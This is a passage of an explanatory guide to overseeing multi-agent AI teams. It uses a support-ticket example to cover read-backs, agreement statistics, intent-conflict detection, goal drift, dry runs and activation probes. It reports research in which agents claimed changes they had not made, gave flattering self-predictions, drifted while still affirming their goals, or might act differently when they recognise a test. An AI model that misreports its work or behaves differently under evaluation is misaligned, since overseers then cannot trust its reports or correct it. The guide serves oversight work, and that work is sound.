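P̄ is the average share of pairs that agree. Three agents form three pairs. On a unanimous ticket, all three pairs agree, so the share is 1. On a split ticket, only one pair agrees, so the share is 1/3. With six unanimous tickets and four split ones:

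P̄ = (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 10 ≈ 0.733

Pₑ is the agreement that chance would give. The agents cast 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 votes for "cleared" out of 30, or half. Two random votes with these odds would both be "yes" a quarter of the time and both "no" a quarter of the time, so Pₑ is 0.5. The result is:

κ = (0.733 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.47

This kappa is close to the 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues found among three models judging answers against OpenAI's specification. But the overseer can learn more from the tickets than from the kappa. The agents disagree on four tickets, all of which have a first reply but no confirmation from the customer. They agree on the three tickets that have neither. The question for the head of support is therefore whether a ticket can count as cleared after the first reply but before the customer confirms.

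Comparing the agents in pairs shows that B and C disagree most, on four tickets. A differs from B on two of these and from C on the other two. The totals also show a difference in strictness, since B calls three tickets cleared, A five and C seven. Zhang and colleagues' judges differed similarly, with Claude 4 Sonnet flagging 48.1% of the answers as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

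Kappa also depends on which tickets the overseer chooses. If the set had four tickets of each unanimous kind and only one of each split kind, P̄ would rise to 0.867 and kappa to 0.73, even though no agent had changed its reading. An overseer should therefore use the same mix of cases before and after rewriting an instruction. Calculating kappa separately for each question also makes sense. In the scientific coding study, the three judges' kappa ranged from 0.55 for one type of testing fault to 0.88 for another, and a single overall figure would have hidden that difference.

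One case per fork may not be enough. He, Nadeem and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After hearing of a lockdown over a deadly virus, it shut a couple inside to protect them. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it let the couple out. In the support example, the overseer could ask about silences of three, ten and thirty days, in case an agent's answer changes with the length of the silence.

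### Whether the intended results can coexist

Agents can give different answers without conflicting. If B only measured confirmed solutions and never reopened a ticket, A could still close the tickets that got no reply. The overseer also needs to know what result each agent intends to produce and whether all the results are compatible.

Acharya, whose definition of divergence uses the combined result of the agents' plans, turns this check into software called an intent graph. It works in five steps:

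1. **Describe the process.** The company supplies a model of its workflow, which lists the states a ticket can have, the states that exclude each other and the words that mean the same state.
2. **Register each intent.** Before an agent acts, the software records the agent's role, the item it will change, the state it expects to find, the state it will leave and anything it depends on. For ticket 212, A's entry might read "open, then closed" and B's "closed without confirmation, then open".
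3. **Link related intents.** The software links two intents if one could affect the other, for example because both concern ticket 212.
4. **Check for conflicts.** It checks whether the final states exclude each other, whether one action removes a condition that both agents need, and whether one agent relies on something the other may change first.
5. **Hold back conflicting actions.** An action goes ahead only once the software finds no conflict or resolves the one it found.

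The graph would flag A and B because ticket 212 can't end up both open and closed. It would miss C's message to the head of support because the message changes no ticket. An overseer could cover this case by registering reports as intents too, along with the definition used for each number.

Some conflicts involve separate records. In one of Acharya's examples, a support agent marks a ticket "resolved with refund" while a compliance agent puts the same customer's transactions on hold. The software can detect this conflict only if someone has thought to connect refunds to holds in the process model beforehand.

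#### How well the intent graph performed

Acharya tested the system in 600 runs across four kinds of business process and three common ways of organising agents. The system found 65.2% of the conflicts, and 27.9% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, for every 100 real conflicts, it would miss about 35 and raise about 234 alarms (65.2 / 0.279), about 169 of them false.

A program rather than a live model simulated the agents' intents in all 600 runs, so the figures don't show how the system would handle a real agent's vague or mistaken description of its plan. Acharya compared the system with a judge that reviewed actions afterwards, but set the judge in advance to find 66% of conflicts and to be correct in 93% of its alarms. The judge's measured results, 66.3% and 93.2%, only reproduce those settings.

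Every workflow completed with the intent graph, compared with 25.1% with the judge. Acharya attributes this to timing, because the judge finds a conflict only after it has done damage. Checking before agents act is sensible, but the system missed a third of the conflicts, and Acharya writes that a missed conflict causes complete workflow failure. This is hard to reconcile with a perfect completion rate. The experiment also didn't include a judge that reviews intents beforehand, which would have separated the effect of timing from that of the graph.

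The process model made little difference. Without it, the system found 65.4% of the conflicts and 28.7% of its alarms were correct, both slightly better than with it. Acharya expects the process model to help more in real companies, where people use more synonyms. That is plausible, but these runs don't support it.

### Comparing an agent with its assignment

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, published in October, take a different approach. Their system for agent teams compares each agent's current goal with the goal the manager agent assigned to it. It combines a similarity score for the two texts with a judgement by a language model:

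D = β(1 − similarity) + (1 − β)(1 − consistency)

Both scores normally run from 0 to 1. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rates how consistent the agent's goal is with its assignment and with the team's overall task. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.55 and raise an alarm when D exceeds 0.35.

D includes the judge's consistency score because goals with similar wording can require different actions, such as finding a restaurant and booking one. Suppose the two texts have a similarity of 0.9 and the judge gives a consistency of 0.1. D is 0.55 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.45 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.46, which triggers an alarm. A less certain judgment of 0.4 would lower D to 0.325, which doesn't trigger one.

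With these settings, wording still counts for slightly more than half of the score. If the judge finds two goals perfectly consistent but their similarity is only 0.3, D is 0.385 and the system raises a false alarm. The similarity score is also computed with a simple hashed-feature technique that is unlikely to recognise paraphrases well. An overseer who adapts the formula to read-backs should probably choose a much smaller β.

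SEPM also compares plans by counting the steps and dependencies that differ and dividing by the total number in the two plans combined. It raises an alarm if the score is above 0.40. If a plan has four steps linked by three dependencies, and A only replaces "wait for the customer to confirm" with "close the ticket", the score is 1/7, or 0.14. This would not raise an alarm, even though it is the change that matters most to the head of support. The system separately flags when agents report different values for the same fact.

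Adding all three checks to SEPM's shared records and memory raised its score on 300 office tasks from 45.3% to 54.7%. The gains on household and web tasks were 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues ran each condition once. They tested the three checks together, so we can't credit the improvement to the goal score alone. They report how many tasks the teams completed but not how many alarms were correct.

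This comparison does not protect against the manager misreading the principal, and a lead agent's approval of plans has the same weakness. The overseer should therefore compare the manager's own read-back with the others.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Comparing every pair of agents' readings takes 3 comparisons for a team of three and 190 for a team of twenty, and it can still miss a conflict. If three agents each plan to reserve 25 of a warehouse's 60 units, any two of them need only 50, but all three need 75.

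*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) represents a team as a graph in which each agent is a point and two agents are connected if their plans involve the same thing. Pairwise checks are enough if the graph is a tree, meaning that it contains no loop. Examples are a sequence in which A hands work to B and B hands it to C, and a team whose members each deal only with one coordinator that holds all the shared information. If there is a loop, every pair may be compatible while the team as a whole is not.

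Suppose agent A will close a ticket only after B has checked it, B will check it only after C has replied, and C will reply only after A has closed all duplicates, including this ticket. Any two of these conditions can be met in some order, but with all three, the agents wait forever. Checking larger groups of readings doesn't solve this in general, because for any group size, a larger loop can pass every check.

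A shared limit needs a different check, since the total may not appear in any agent's plan. An overseer can find the warehouse problem by adding up the reservations, but the total can change once the agents start. Heng argues that each shared limit needs an owner, such as a program that tracks the total and refuses any action that would exceed the limit.

Heng tested this using GPT-6 Sol on a three-agent team with a joint limit of 20 command runs. An ordinary team exceeded the limit in all five trials, typically using about 70 runs. Showing the agents the current count brought the median down to 29, but the team still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the software refused the 21st run, no team went over. Fixed quotas for each agent also worked. Each condition had only five trials, but the difference is large and suggests that agreeing on a limit in the read-backs won't be enough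 to keep a team within it.

#### Words that stop matching around a loop

The same problem can affect vocabulary. Suppose A and B agree that A's "cleared" means B's "resolved", B and C agree that "resolved" means C's "handled", and A and C agree that "cleared" means C's "closed". If C uses "handled" and "closed" for different things, the three translations together wrongly treat them as the same. The overseer can find this by translating one of C's terms from agent to agent and back to C, then checking whether the same term comes back.

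Such loops are common in at least one setting, the matches that software proposes between the vocabularies of several databases. Heng examined 45 sets of these matches, and 23 contained a clash of this kind that no pairwise check could detect.

In a separate experiment with 40 tasks, different agents matched different pairs of vocabularies, and nine of the combined results contained a clash. A pairwise check found none, while a check of the whole network found all nine. When one agent saw all the vocabularies together, it left no clashes. An overseer should therefore give the comparing model every read-back at once and also ask it about pairs.

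The system was worse at repairing conflicts than at detecting them. It told every agent involved in a clash about the problem, and each dropped its own match. The agents removed 47 matches to fix nine clashes, and overall accuracy fell slightly. A conflict list should name one person or agent to make each correction.

#### What a comparison can't find out

Even a perfect comparison can show that the readings conflict but not which one the principal meant. Heng gave a model a log of changes to a setting and asked for the current version. When the log was complete, the model got all 40 tasks right. When the last event was hidden and three answers were equally possible, it got between 12 and 17 right, about as many as guessing would. Longer reasoning, a second agent as verifier and a vote over five answers didn't help. Adding one sentence with the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

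If the agents can't learn from anything they can read what the head of support meant by "cleared", the comparing model can't either. It should pass the deciding case to the principal instead of picking the most likely reading itself.

### When to raise an alarm

A comparison can produce more possible conflicts than anyone has time to check. Whether one deserves an alarm depends on what a check costs and what a miss would cost. Let p be the probability that the conflict is real, c the cost of checking an alarm, and m the cost of repairing a conflict that nobody caught. If catching it early avoids the repair, the alarm is worthwhile when:

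p > c / m

Suppose the head of support needs 10 minutes to check an alarm, and a missed clash takes five hours to repair. The threshold is 10/300, or 3.3%. If the repair takes 30 minutes, the threshold is 10/30, or 33%.

At the rates in Acharya's simulation, for every 100 real conflicts, the system would catch 65 and someone would spend about 39 hours checking 234 alarms. If each conflict would otherwise take five hours to repair, catching 65 saves about 325 hours, so the system would be worth having even though most of its alarms are false. If each repair took 30 minutes, it would save only about 33 hours, less than the time spent checking. These estimates assume that people check the two-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, which the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts gives us reason to doubt.

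Scores such as SEPM's are not probabilities, so the overseer can't compare them directly with c/m. They first need a set of read-backs that people have already checked for conflicts. Suppose such a set contains 100 pairs, 20 of them with real conflicts, and the overseer tries three alarm levels. The numbers are invented:

| Alarm when the score exceeds | Real conflicts found | False alarms | Total cost if a miss takes 5 hours | Total cost if a miss takes 30 minutes |
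|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 2 | 52 hours | 7 hours |
| 0.35 | 16 | 12 | 24.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 0.20 | 19 | 40 | 14.8 hours | 10.3 hours |

The totals include 10 minutes for each alarm and the time needed to repair each missed conflict. The lowest level is best when a missed conflict takes five hours to repair, and the middle level is best when it takes 30 minutes.

The rule applies to the extra alarms at each step, not to the average. Lowering the level from 0.35 to 0.20 adds 31 alarms, of which 3, or about 10%, are real. That is well above the 3.3% needed to justify the change when repairs take five hours, but below the 33% needed when they take 30 minutes.

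A team may need different thresholds for different actions. If B is about to send messages that nobody can take back, and the overseer judges a mistake to be as bad as losing 50 hours of work, the threshold falls to 0.33%. With a threshold that low, it is simpler for someone to check every difference between the readings before B sends anything.

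## Checking whether agents act on the readings they stated

A list of conflicts between read-backs helps only if the agents act as they said they would. Agent B may write that only a customer's confirmation clears a ticket because that sounds right for its role, and then close tickets much as A does. It may follow its stated reading for an hour, then lose it when the software condenses a long conversation. Or a customer may never reply, and B may accept something less than confirmation. A read-back is therefore evidence of what an agent will do, but the overseer still has to check what it actually does.

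Cemri and colleagues attribute 13.2% of the failures in their catalogue to a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. That figure covers reasoning at any step, so an overseer can't use it to estimate how often a read-back will be wrong. Other researchers have compared models' statements with their behaviour more directly.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine tests of sycophancy, policy violations, lying under pressure and other behaviour. In one test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each exam subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with its behaviour. A correlation of 0 would mean the two are unrelated.

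| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models that saw their own record in other conditions reached 0.19, but a different model reading the same record reached 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models was a better guide than either (0.53), and using it required no questions. The answers therefore seem to draw mostly on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, with little specific to the model. They were also flattering, as models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general. Frontier models did not do detectably better.

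These low correlations are a good reason to distrust the answer to "What will you avoid?", but they don't make read-backs worthless, because a read-back asks only what an instruction requires and can stay in the agent's context to guide the work. An overseer could also ask where a capable agent in the same role would be most likely to cut corners, since the general question was at least as accurate and less biased.

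*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains why such predictions are hard. The model would have to simulate the situation, including its tools, and have an accurate picture of itself. When B answers a question about a silent ticket, it hasn't yet had two reminders go unanswered.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its next answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations helped a separate model predict answers to related cases, for every model tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit with five predictors, the strongest being Claude Opus 4.8. Extra training in self-explanation made the strong predictors do worse, because the trained models gave confident, specific accounts that were often wrong. Training worked better in *Evaluating and Improving LLM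 Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), where models improved at saying whether a change to the prompt would change their answer, though from a low starting level. The tasks differed, which may explain the disagreement, so an overseer should test read-backs on the kind of work the team will do.

### Why the form of the question matters

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in 24 models. The researchers first asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and used its answers to rank 16 values. They then built a second ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas and measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation.

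When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a value every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the first part, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, so only firmly stated preferences counted. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

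So a large gap can come from forcing a model to state a preference it doesn't have. A read-back form should allow "not decided" as an answer, but the check on behaviour should require a decision, because real work does. B can write "it depends" about a silent ticket on the form, but on Friday evening it has to either close the ticket or leave it open.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This helped a few models but made others, including all the Claude models, less consistent. They cite earlier work where a similar technique improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. Copying a whole read-back into an agent's standing instructions may therefore do little, and one sentence about what counts as "cleared" is more likely to help.

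### What the agent's written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can look there for the reading an agent is using. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which reasoning models that relied on a hint in the prompt mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, but it also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be reliable when a model needs it to do the task. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so written reasoning is a less complete guide than it was.

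An agent's reasoning is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If B writes "no reply for ten days, so I can close this", the overseer has a clear reason to step in. The overseer learns much less when B's reasoning repeats its read-back.

### A dry run with fresh cases

A dry run tests whether an agent's read-back predicts its decisions. No study has tested this exact procedure on a team, but it adapts the method researchers use to evaluate explanations.

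1. **Choose fresh cases on which the competing readings differ.** The agent should not have seen them in the read-back.
2. **Write down the predictions.** Someone other than the agent works out from the read-back how it should decide each case, and notes any case the read-back doesn't settle.
3. **Let a copy of the agent do the work.** It should have its usual prompt and tools and a realistic queue on a test system, so that it actually closes a ticket or leaves it open.
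4. **Count the matches, then look at what the mismatches have in common.**

The choice of cases matters a good deal. In the earlier comparison of ten made-up tickets, A and B disagreed on only two, so an agent that stated B's reading but acted on A's would have matched its own read-back on the other eight.

Suppose the overseer picks ten better tickets. Each customer has received a fix, and none has said that it worked. B's stated reading would leave all ten open, and A's would close them all. In the dry run, B leaves six open and closes four, so it matches its read-back in 60% of cases. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain this figure is:

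(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of matches, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, so B might follow its stated reading in anywhere from about 31% to 83% of such cases.

| Matches | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| 30 of 50 | 46–72% |
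| 60 of 100 | 50–69% |

An agent that departs from its stated reading a quarter of the time could still get a perfect score on ten cases. The formula also holds only if the cases are independent and typical of the work, so ten variations on one ticket would be even weaker evidence.

The mismatches can still be informative. Suppose that in all four tickets B closed, the customer's last message was "Thanks, I'll try that." B probably counted the thanks as confirmation. If so, it did act on its stated reading, but the word "confirms" can also be read in more than one way, and the head of support can clarify it in one sentence. If the four tickets have nothing in common, the overseer should run each case several times to see whether B makes the same decision each time.

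*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people and models predict another model's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. An overseer could similarly ask a separate model to predict B's decisions from B's role and instruction alone, and then again with B's read-back. If the model gets the same number right both times, the read-back hasn't improved its predictions.

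An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule this out in their evaluations, and a queue of ten very similar tickets would make an agent more likely to recognise the test.

### Plans and goals over a long task

An agent that passes a dry run can still depart from its reading later. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three fairly small models write a plan and then work with it in their context. A program checked whether each run carried out the steps in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. On tests of household tasks, web browsing and software repair, 12–45% of runs did, compared with 42–68% on a fourth test, also of web tasks. The models followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but 5–21% of those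 with six or seven.

These figures are rough. The program's verdicts agreed only weakly with those of two human judges (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), though the judges agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). An agent that skips a step may also have found it unnecessary rather than changed its reading. But a good-looking plan was little assurance of success, since in the household tasks a judge's rating of the plan had almost no correlation with success (0.18 at most).

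DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household tasks when the plan was only in its context, and 84% when the software enforced the plan's structure by splitting the work into subgoals and handing them out in order. A support system could similarly keep a ticket open until a confirmation is on record, regardless of what B remembers of its read-back.

Habits from training are one likely reason agents depart from the readings they stated. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that without an explicit plan, the agent fell back on workflows from training, which were often incomplete. A poor plan hurt performance more than no plan, so an overseer shouldn't hold an agent to a bad plan for the sake of consistency.

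Newer models keep to a goal much better. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls per game. An AI reviewer sampled actions from each quarter of a run and judged whether they served the task and whether they followed the original plan. For the three agents reviewed, 96–100% of actions served the task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, typically because someone had approved an addition. An overseer should therefore record approved changes and compare the work with the latest version of the reading.

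This is good evidence that current agents don't forget what they are building, but weaker evidence that they understood the request, because the reviewer judged each action against its own understanding of the task. A reviewer that took "cleared" to mean closed would judge A to be on task all week.

#### Drift under pressure and after a handover

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and found some drift in every agent they tested. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated fund and had to maximise profit, while messages from others urged it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably.

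The newer models did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When one support agent takes over from another, it seems sensible to ask the new agent for its read-back before it sees the previous agent's log.

Some of this apparent drift came from a difference in how agents read the instructions. With an earlier prompt, agents often wrote that they were pursuing profit, which sounded right, but left part of the money in the wrong shares. Their transcripts pointed to an ambiguity in the prompt, which hadn't made clear that the budget included shares they already held. Once Menon and colleagues stated this explicitly, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently, while most other models improved only slightly or not at all.

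An agent can also lose part of its reading when the software summarises earlier conversation to save space. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that these summaries can silently drop rules. They tended to keep general prohibitions but lose rules specific to one organisation, and "without upsetting customers" is such a rule. The proposed remedy is to keep these rules outside the text being summarised. This works only for rules that someone can quote, which is another reason to have the agent's reading in writing.

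### Problem Drift in discussions

Agents can also move away from a task by talking about it. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call this problem drift. They had three agents with different expert personas debate a task for seven rounds and give a joint answer after each. They scored every answer from 0 to 1 against a known solution, and defined a measure called FOCUS as the change in the score from one round to the next:

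FOCUSᵣ = Mᵣ − Mᵣ₋₁

M is the score and r is the round. Suppose a team scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in its first five rounds. The FOCUS values, which are the changes in score from one round to the next, are +0.1, −0.4, +0.1 and +0.3. They add up to −0.3 by the third round, so the debate has drifted, and to +0.1 by the fifth, so it has recovered. The sum always equals the latest score minus the first, so an overseer who checked it only after the fifth round would miss the dip.

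| Task | Debates that drifted at some point | Share of those that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) | 6.6% | 18.5% |

Much of the drift in the first two tasks is probably slight, because a reworded translation can be just as good and still score a little lower. The IFEval result is more worrying for an overseer, because after seven rounds 11.8% of those debates had a worse answer than after the first round and only 6.1% had a better one. But in 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two rounds, so the experiment made them talk longer than most teams would need to. It also used old models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B.

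Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. The most common problem was a lack of progress (60 cases), in which agents repeated themselves and then made small, harmful changes. In 35 cases, the agents neglected the task's requirements, which is the problem closest to a change in how they read the instruction. FOCUS can't distinguish these causes because it records only that the answer got worse.

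It also needs a known right answer. Becker and colleagues tried a judge model that compared successive answers without one. The judge found 57% of the drift, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers instead used the known answers to decide when to intervene, repeating the faulty round reduced the number of drifting debates on one set of exam questions from 49 out of 373 to about 36, and advice from a fourth agent reduced it to about 40.

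A principal can supply the right answers for a few probe cases. If the head of support decides ten tickets in advance, and the team's decisions match nine at the start, nine on Tuesday, six on Wednesday and seven on Thursday, the FOCUS values for the three days are 0, −0.3 and +0.1. With only ten tickets, Wednesday's drop could be chance, but it would justify reading that day's log.

### Checks while the agents work

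The first actions deserve the closest look because Yagubyan found that when runs of the same agent diverged, they usually did so within two steps. B said in its read-back that it would begin by messaging the 90 silent customers. If it begins by closing tickets instead, the overseer can stop it before it has done much. Checking the ticket system is safer than relying on B's account of its progress, because agents in CooperBench sometimes reported changes they had not made.

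The overseer can also set up automatic tests of the agents' combined work. For the support team, a program could flag any ticket that one agent closes and another reopens, any customer who hears from two agents on the same day, and any reported total that differs from the number of confirmations on record. *3D GameDev Arena* offers some indirect support for testing the combined result. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly the same on functional tests (59.8 and 59.4), yet players chose GPT-6 Astra's games in 66% of comparisons and Kimi K3's in 27%. Kimi K3 mostly checked code without running the game, while GPT-6 Astra mostly ran full builds and tried the game in a browser. The agents also used different harnesses, so testing may not explain the whole difference in players' choices.

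Repeated read-backs are useful at milestones, such as a handover, a summary of the context or the halfway point. The overseer should use the same form each time and ask about any answer that changes. An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the agent is still acting on its reading, because Menon's agents kept affirming the goal while they departed from it. The overseer should therefore pair each repeated read-back with a count of what the agent did.

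The measure of drift that Menon and colleagues used for investments can be adapted to count decisions:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (decisions that fit the reading − decisions that go against it) / all decisions

Suppose B decides 20 tickets on Wednesday. Twelve decisions fit its stated reading, four go against it, and four are unclear. Drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (12 − 4)/20 = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unclear decision counts as half a decision against the reading, so if there were none, drift would be the share of decisions that go against it. Calculating drift separately for each day shows whether B recovers, which a running total would obscure.

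### Reading an interpretation from inside the model

A more direct check would examine the agent's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) rather than its statements. Three studies from 2026 come close to identifying an agent's interpretation this way.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, gave six small open models messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. The messages ended with identical words, and only an earlier clause showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, identified the sender's wish almost perfectly in all six models, even with phrasings it had not seen. When the sender only implied the wish, the probe was right 87–95% of the time. Yet one model, Qwen2.5-3B, respected a wish for appreciation in only 65% of its replies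 and gave unwanted feedback in the rest. Adjusting its activations during the reply raised this to 98%.

Three of the six models showed a clear gap of this kind. An agent can therefore register what the principal meant and still act on something else, in which case explaining the instruction again may not help. But the probe could only distinguish between two meanings that Kwon had picked in advance, so an overseer would need to know that "cleared" could be read in both ways before training one.

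Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, removed that restriction by training an interpreter that reads the activations from a model's response and lists the instructions they represent. For Qwen3.5-9B, it recovered 77% of the instructions on average, with 98% for simple requests and 76% for prompts with many constraints. Of the items it listed, 2% had no support. GPT-5.5, given only the text of the response, recovered 59%.

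The interpreter shows which instructions a model has registered, not which ones it follows. It recovered instructions even from prompts the model refused. For the support team, it would probably list "clear the backlog" for all three agents and miss the difference between them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal. Their probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, but all of the next five moves only 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. They also reconstructed the model's internal map of the grid, which was blurry and often wrong about walls. About 58% of the model's bad moves would have been good ones on that map, so many of its errors came from a mistaken picture of the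 grid rather than disregard for the goal. When B closes a ticket it had promised to leave open, an overseer would similarly want to know whether B misunderstood the situation or disregarded its promise.

None of the three studies examined how an agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction during a long task, and the largest model they tested had about 32 billion parameters. Their methods also require access to the model's activations, which a company doesn't get when it uses a closed model such as Claude or GPT through the developer's service.

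## Settling a conflict and recognising false agreement

Suppose that on Wednesday morning, a comparison of the read-backs shows that A is about to close the 90 silent tickets, which B counts as unsolved. The overseer should first hold back the actions that could make things worse, so A should not close those tickets yet and B should not message their customers. Both can carry on with the other 310, where their readings lead to much the same work.

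### From an alarm to one amended instruction

The overseer then decides whether the difference matters. Besides weighing the downsides, as when setting an alarm threshold, the overseer can ask what would be different on Friday if each agent acted on its own reading. Different readings of "by Friday" would hardly matter, but if the agents kept their own meanings of "cleared", the status of 90 tickets would depend on which agent acted last.

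If the difference does matter, an existing rule may settle it. Some organisations have a stated order of authority for deciding between sources that disagree. It might put the company's written policy first, then the head of support, then the lead agent, then each agent's standing instructions. If the policy lets staff close a ticket after two unanswered reminders, the overseer can apply it without asking anyone.

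An order of authority only ranks sources, though, so it can't show what one person meant by "cleared" in a single sentence. It can still specify who should decide, and who decides if the head of support can't be reached. If nobody is available, the safest course is usually to leave the 90 tickets as they are and mention them in the report.

Once the head of support has answered, every agent should receive the same amended text, including C, which had no part in the alarm. If the overseer corrected only A, the team would be working from two different instructions. The message could read:

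> This replaces Monday's instruction. A ticket is cleared when the customer confirms the solution. Clear as many as you can by 5 p.m. on Friday. Agent B will send one reminder to each customer who has not written for ten days and leave the ticket open. Agent B will also reopen any ticket that an agent has closed since Monday without a confirmation. Report cleared and unconfirmed tickets as two separate numbers.

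The first sentence tells the agents not to combine the old text with the new. The two sentences about B cover work already done and keep three agents from each sending a reminder.

The overseer then repeats the probe cases, adds a few new ones, and again collects each agent's answers before the other agents can see them. C needs the closest check because it has already reported the job as done. If C still counts a ticket as cleared after the first reply, the held actions should stay on hold. Filing the head of support's answer where next month's team will find it also helps.

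No study has tested this whole sequence on a team of agents, but the evidence is better for the step that takes up the principal's time.

### Questions worth the principal's time

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from real reports of software faults. A model could then put questions to a simulated user, who had the complete report, before an agent attempted the repair. They compared several questioners on 250 reports:

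| Questioner | Average number of questions | Repairs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Small model trained to ask useful questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model leads GPT-5 by three repairs, so the two are effectively tied. More importantly, the small model needed about two fewer questions per report.

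As the number of questions rose, success levelled off because the user could answer a smaller share of them. Even GPT-5 succeeded only 37% of the time in asking for something that the full report contained and the shortened one lacked. Bad questions may also do harm. When the researchers trained the small model without a reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the tasks, barely more than with no questions at all. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think the useless exchanges cluttered the agent's context.

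How often a detail is missing is also a poor guide to its value. The software version was missing from only 3% of the unclear reports examined, but its absence seemed to matter a good deal. The most valuable information was evidence of the fault itself, such as an error message. The estimates overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Before an agent asks a question, an overseer can therefore check whether the answer would change what the agents do and whether the person being asked can give it. That person can answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the optimal version?" A good question for the head of support describes a ticket: "This customer received a possible fix ten days ago and has not replied. Should we close the ticket on Friday?" If asked about the right balance between speed and satisfaction, the head of support would probably write a paragraph that A and B could interpret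 differently.

The simulated user never forgot anything or lost patience, and all the tasks concerned software. Extra questions could stop helping sooner with a busy manager.

### Why talking it out is risky

Letting A and B discuss the matter and tell the overseer what they decide may be easier, but whether it works depends on what they disagree about.

Pitre and colleagues studied 3,211 failed debates, mostly from small open models, and recorded how the majority's answer changed from the first round to the last. On five sets of questions about finance, medicine and other factual subjects, discussion corrected the majority more often than it made it wrong. In medicine, where agents could consult textbooks, a wrong majority became right in 56% of debates, and a right one became wrong in fewer than 1%. On the sixth set, which asked for ethical judgements, discussion corrected the majority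 in 3% of debates and made it wrong in 12%. A dispute about the meaning of "cleared" is more like the ethical questions, because the agents can't look up the answer.

Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger teams more often overrode a minority that was right. Agents also grew more confident over the rounds even when they were wrong, so one agent's certainty is a poor reason for another to give way.

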